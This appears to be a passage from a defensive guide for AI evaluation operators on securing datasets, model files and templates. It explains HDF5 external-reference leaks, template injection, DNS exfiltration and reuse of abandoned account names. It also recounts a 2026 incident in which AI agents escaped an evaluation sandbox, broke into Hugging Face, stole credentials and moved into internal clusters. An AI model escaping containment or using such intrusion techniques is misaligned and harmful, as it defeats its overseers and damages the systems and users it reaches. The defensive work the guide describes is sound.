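Programs can still switch this mode off or run on an older PyTorch, and one overlooked file is enough to let code run. In January 2026 the developers of transformers fixed a function that loaded a checkpoint's random-number settings. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, it was the only loading call in its source file that didn't turn on the restricted mode, so users of PyTorch versions before 2.6 had no protection when that function ran.

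Safetensors is a format for storing model weights without pickle. The file starts with a header that lists each block of numbers by name, type, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without calling any function named in the file.

This protects users while they load the weights, but it leaves several other risks:

- The same repository may contain Python code, a configuration file or a prompt template, and safetensors has no effect on those.
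- The loader may have a bug that a malformed file can exploit, though a simple format makes this less likely.
- The weights may belong to a model that someone trained to misbehave. If a tampered model grades an evaluation, it can favor certain answers without running any hidden code.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually requires loading the pickle, which would run any malicious code in it.

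### Files that refer to other files

HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets, lets a file keep its data in a separate file. A weather laboratory might have a small HDF5 file that describes a grid of temperatures and refers to a larger file of raw measurements. Software that opens the first file then reads the second as well.

The feature dates from 1998 and works well among colleagues, but on a public service, a stranger can upload an HDF5 file that refers to one of the service's own files and read private data without running any code. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* calls this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its access on behalf of someone who has none.

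Even a plain table can refer to other files. In an image dataset, a CSV column often gives each picture's file name. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the datasets library didn't check such names properly in versions up to 5.0.0. This flaw, called path traversal, meant that a name could point to a file outside the dataset's folder, and the library would include that file when the user saved or uploaded the dataset. OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026) describes a similar risk with archives, where links that a local attacker had planted could make the same library unpack files into the wrong place.

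The safe alternative is a self-contained file, such as a Parquet table with the images stored inside it. If a dataset needs references, the software should resolve each one, including any links, and reject any that lead outside the dataset's folder. The HDF Group recommends rejecting external storage in HDF5 files unless a service needs it, and applying the same rule to plugins and the format's other kinds of link.

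### Templates that evaluate expressions

A template is text with gaps for a program to fill. If the name is Ada, `Dear {{ name }}` becomes "Dear Ada". Jinja, a template language common in Python software, also evaluates expressions, so `{{ price * quantity }}` becomes 12 if the price is 3 and the quantity is 4. A dataset's configuration can use a template to describe hundreds of similar file addresses in one line. A chat model's template turns a conversation into the single text that the model reads.

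Python objects have links to other objects, and without restrictions a template expression may follow them to functions that open files or run commands. A program that evaluates template text from an untrusted source has a weakness called template injection.

According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, most earlier public cases on AI platforms involved chat templates in model files. Two programs for running models, llama-cpp-python and SGLang, evaluated such templates without restrictions. Operators therefore have to check a model's template even if its weights are in a safe format.

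Plain substitution is the safest alternative. Python's `string.Template`, for example, replaces `$name` with a value and evaluates nothing. Chat templates usually need loops and conditions, so they require restricted rendering, in which the template engine blocks access to risky parts of objects. Jinja's sandboxed mode does this.

Restricted rendering greatly reduces the risk of code execution but can't rule it out, because the restrictions may have gaps. trackr.live lists a 2025 flaw in Jinja. The sandboxed mode doesn't stop a template from using up time or memory, for example with nested loops. A template can read whatever the program passes to it, so the program should pass only the text and numbers it needs. Even a template that stays within the restrictions can spoil an evaluation by adding a hint to every prompt.

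### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents escaped through the package server, they used uploaded datasets to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a malicious dataset abused two code-execution paths in the company's data processing: "a remote-code dataset loader" and a template injection in a dataset's configuration. Code then ran on a processing worker, one of the machines that prepare uploaded data for display and search. From there the agents took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

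The company published more detail on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and the first path turned out not to involve code execution. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarizes both paths:

1. The agents uploaded HDF5 files that referred to local files on the worker. The service read those files, which exposed passwords, access tokens and the worker's source code.
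2. Later, the agents used template injection to run Python code on the workers.

Elastic, a security software company, says both attacks targeted the same loader, which took its instructions from a configuration file, so the "remote-code dataset loader" in the first disclosure was probably not an old-style loading script. Still, trackr.live is right that removing scripts from a library on users' laptops doesn't show how a company's servers handle uploads.

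According to Forkast, the first path took a single upload, which made the service return the worker's secrets and source code as rows of a dataset. The source code may have helped the agents find the second path, though none of these accounts establishes that.

Other weaknesses made the damage worse. noze reports that one stolen credential gave administrator access to several clusters because someone had set up its account incorrectly. Workers could also request cloud credentials from an internal address, which Hugging Face blocked after the incident.

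According to the Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had changed any public models or datasets. It closed the two paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

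Outside evidence about how the agents got in is limited. The security company HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files the agents had left in two public repositories. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) says these files cover only part of one day of the five-day intrusion and show neither of the two entry paths.

Some later accounts blamed a vulnerability in HDF5. The HDF Group disagrees, saying that the files were valid and the library worked as documented, so updating it would not have helped. A scanner that matches package versions against known flaws would also have found nothing wrong with HDF5. But a feature that is safe only among trusted users still needs a safe mode for others. The HDF Group accepts some responsibility and is developing a setting for untrusted files that would deny outside references by default where appropriate.

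### Why an address filter did not help

According to noze, Hugging Face's loader had a list of permitted web addresses, but the list applied only to remote destinations. A worker that reads a file from its own disk contacts no other machine, so such a list doesn't block it. The stolen contents then left in the service's normal replies to its users.

The program also evaluates templates inside the worker. If a template produces a web address, the program has to evaluate the template before it can check the address, so any harmful expression runs before the check.

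An address filter can still limit what malicious code does next, but the agents communicated through public websites and Hugging Face's own public datasets, which many companies would allow. Workers therefore need limits on the files they can read and the expressions they can evaluate, as well as network rules.

### Preparing datasets and models before a run

In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that data-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny. Evaluation operators have an easier job than Hugging Face, which has to process whatever its users upload. Operators can choose a few datasets and models and prepare them before any agent starts.

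Operators should prefer plain formats: CSV, JSON or Parquet for data and safetensors for weights. They should look for an existing version in one of these formats before converting anything, and should still check for columns that contain file names.

**Operators convert everything else in a disposable virtual machine.** A connected machine first downloads the original files without opening them. The disposable machine, like the one for scanning packages, has no credentials, private files or network connection, and it writes the converted files to an empty disk. If the original dataset's script downloads more data from another website, operators have to fetch that data before the conversion too.

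IMDA similarly advises companies to disable or tightly control dataset code and template execution, use isolated short-lived workers and keep few credentials on them. A conversion worker needs no network connection, and blocking only web traffic doesn't isolate it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's code sandbox, which blocked web traffic but allowed DNS lookups. Researchers at the security company Check Point used those lookups to send commands in and get results out, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

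If a template's inputs are known in advance, operators can render it once in the disposable worker and store the text. Chat templates have to run during the evaluation because the conversation keeps changing. They should run in restricted mode with a time limit, in a process without credentials.

Operators should pin each dataset or model repository to a full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. If a program doesn't specify a revision, it normally gets the current one, which the owner can change at any time. The datasets library accepts the hash through the `revision` argument, according to the copy of its documentation at Tessl.

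Models with their own code may need two pins, one for the weights and one for the code, because the code can come from a different repository. Transformers has a separate `code_revision` setting for the code. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists a change that passes this setting to every loader in the library's pipelines, so some loaders probably weren't receiving it before.

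Operators should scan the converted files because agents and evaluation programs will open those. Conversion can also add material that wasn't in the original, such as a local file that the dataset referred to. To catch this, operators can put a made-up password in the worker's environment and in a file on its disk, then search the output for it. They should also check the table's columns and number of rows. A malware scanner adds some protection but will miss things, as it does with packages.

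### Abandoned account names

An address on a model hub usually consists of an account name and a repository name. Suppose a university group publishes a dataset at `oldlab/reviews` and later deletes its account. If the hub lets people reuse deleted names, a stranger can register `oldlab` and publish a different dataset called `reviews`. Benchmark code that contains the old address will download the stranger's files without an error. Renaming an account can create the same problem by freeing the old name.

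In 2025, Unit 42 registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered models from those accounts, so Unit 42 was able to run its own code on those services.

The rules that prevent dependency confusion don't help here because the address leads to the correct hub, but a full commit hash does help. Polars, a library for working with tables, builds each Hugging Face download address from the repository's name and the revision. If the revision is the original commit hash, the download fails because the stranger's repository has no matching commit. A branch name such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0` doesn't protect against this, since the new owner can create those too.

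The hash helps only if operators recorded it while the real owner controlled the account. When they pin an old dataset for the first time, they should check that the account existed when the benchmark came out and that the number of rows matches the benchmark's paper. They can also ask the benchmark's authors for a hash. Popularity is poor evidence of safety. HiddenLayer reports finding malicious code in a repository that was among the most popular on Hugging Face, with over 200,000 downloads in a day.

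Operators who keep their own copy are safe from later changes of ownership and, as with container images, from deletions.

### One manifest for all the files

Datasets, model files and templates can go in the same signed manifest as packages. This example uses invented hashes and sizes:

```
release 2026-10-01
5b1e...      48210  files/a-1.0-py3-none-any.whl
7d20...   18350112  data/reviews/train.parquet
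e94b...  988097824  models/small/model.safetensors
02fa...        612  models/small/config.json
b8c3...       1904  models/small/chat_template.jinja
```

Configuration files and templates need their own entries because changing either can alter what a model does, even if its weights stay the same.

For a converted file, the manifest contains the hash of the result, which nobody can compare directly with the original on the hub. Operators should therefore record where each converted file came from:

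```
data/reviews/train.parquet
  source     oldlab/reviews, commit 4c7f...
  original   sha256:a318...
  converter  image sha256:66d0...
```

With this record, a reviewer can repeat the conversion and compare the two tables. If the hashes don't match, the reviewer should compare the rows, because the files may differ only in small ways, such as compression.

Agents can load the files from a read-only disk or from an internal server. PLAID, a library that loads datasets, supports a private Hugging Face mirror. When `HF_ENDPOINT` is set to the mirror's address, PLAID downloads the whole dataset and loads it from disk. A read-only disk is simpler if agents don't need to practice downloading.

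The hash and signature checks are the same for every file, but the other tests differ.

| Item | Loading test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Install it with strict hash checking | The task's known solution works |
| Dataset | Load it with no network and no loading scripts | The columns and rows match the record, and the made-up password is absent |
| Model weights | Load them with remote code off | A fixed prompt gives the expected result |
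| Prompt template | Render it in restricted mode with a time limit | A sample conversation gives exactly the stored text |

A model's numerical results can vary slightly between types of chip, so the weight test should allow small differences. The template test should require identical text, because even an extra space can affect a model's answer.

Operators should also check that the restrictions work. They can try to load a dataset whose script only creates an empty file, and an HDF5 file that refers to a harmless file outside its folder. Both attempts should fail.

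The manifest can't cover files that an agent creates during the run, and these can pose the same risks outside the sandbox. For example, if an agent saves its answers as a pickle file, the agent's code can run when a grading program outside the sandbox loads it. The task should ask for answers in a plain format such as JSON or CSV. If the answer has to be a program or a model, the grader should open it in a second sandbox.
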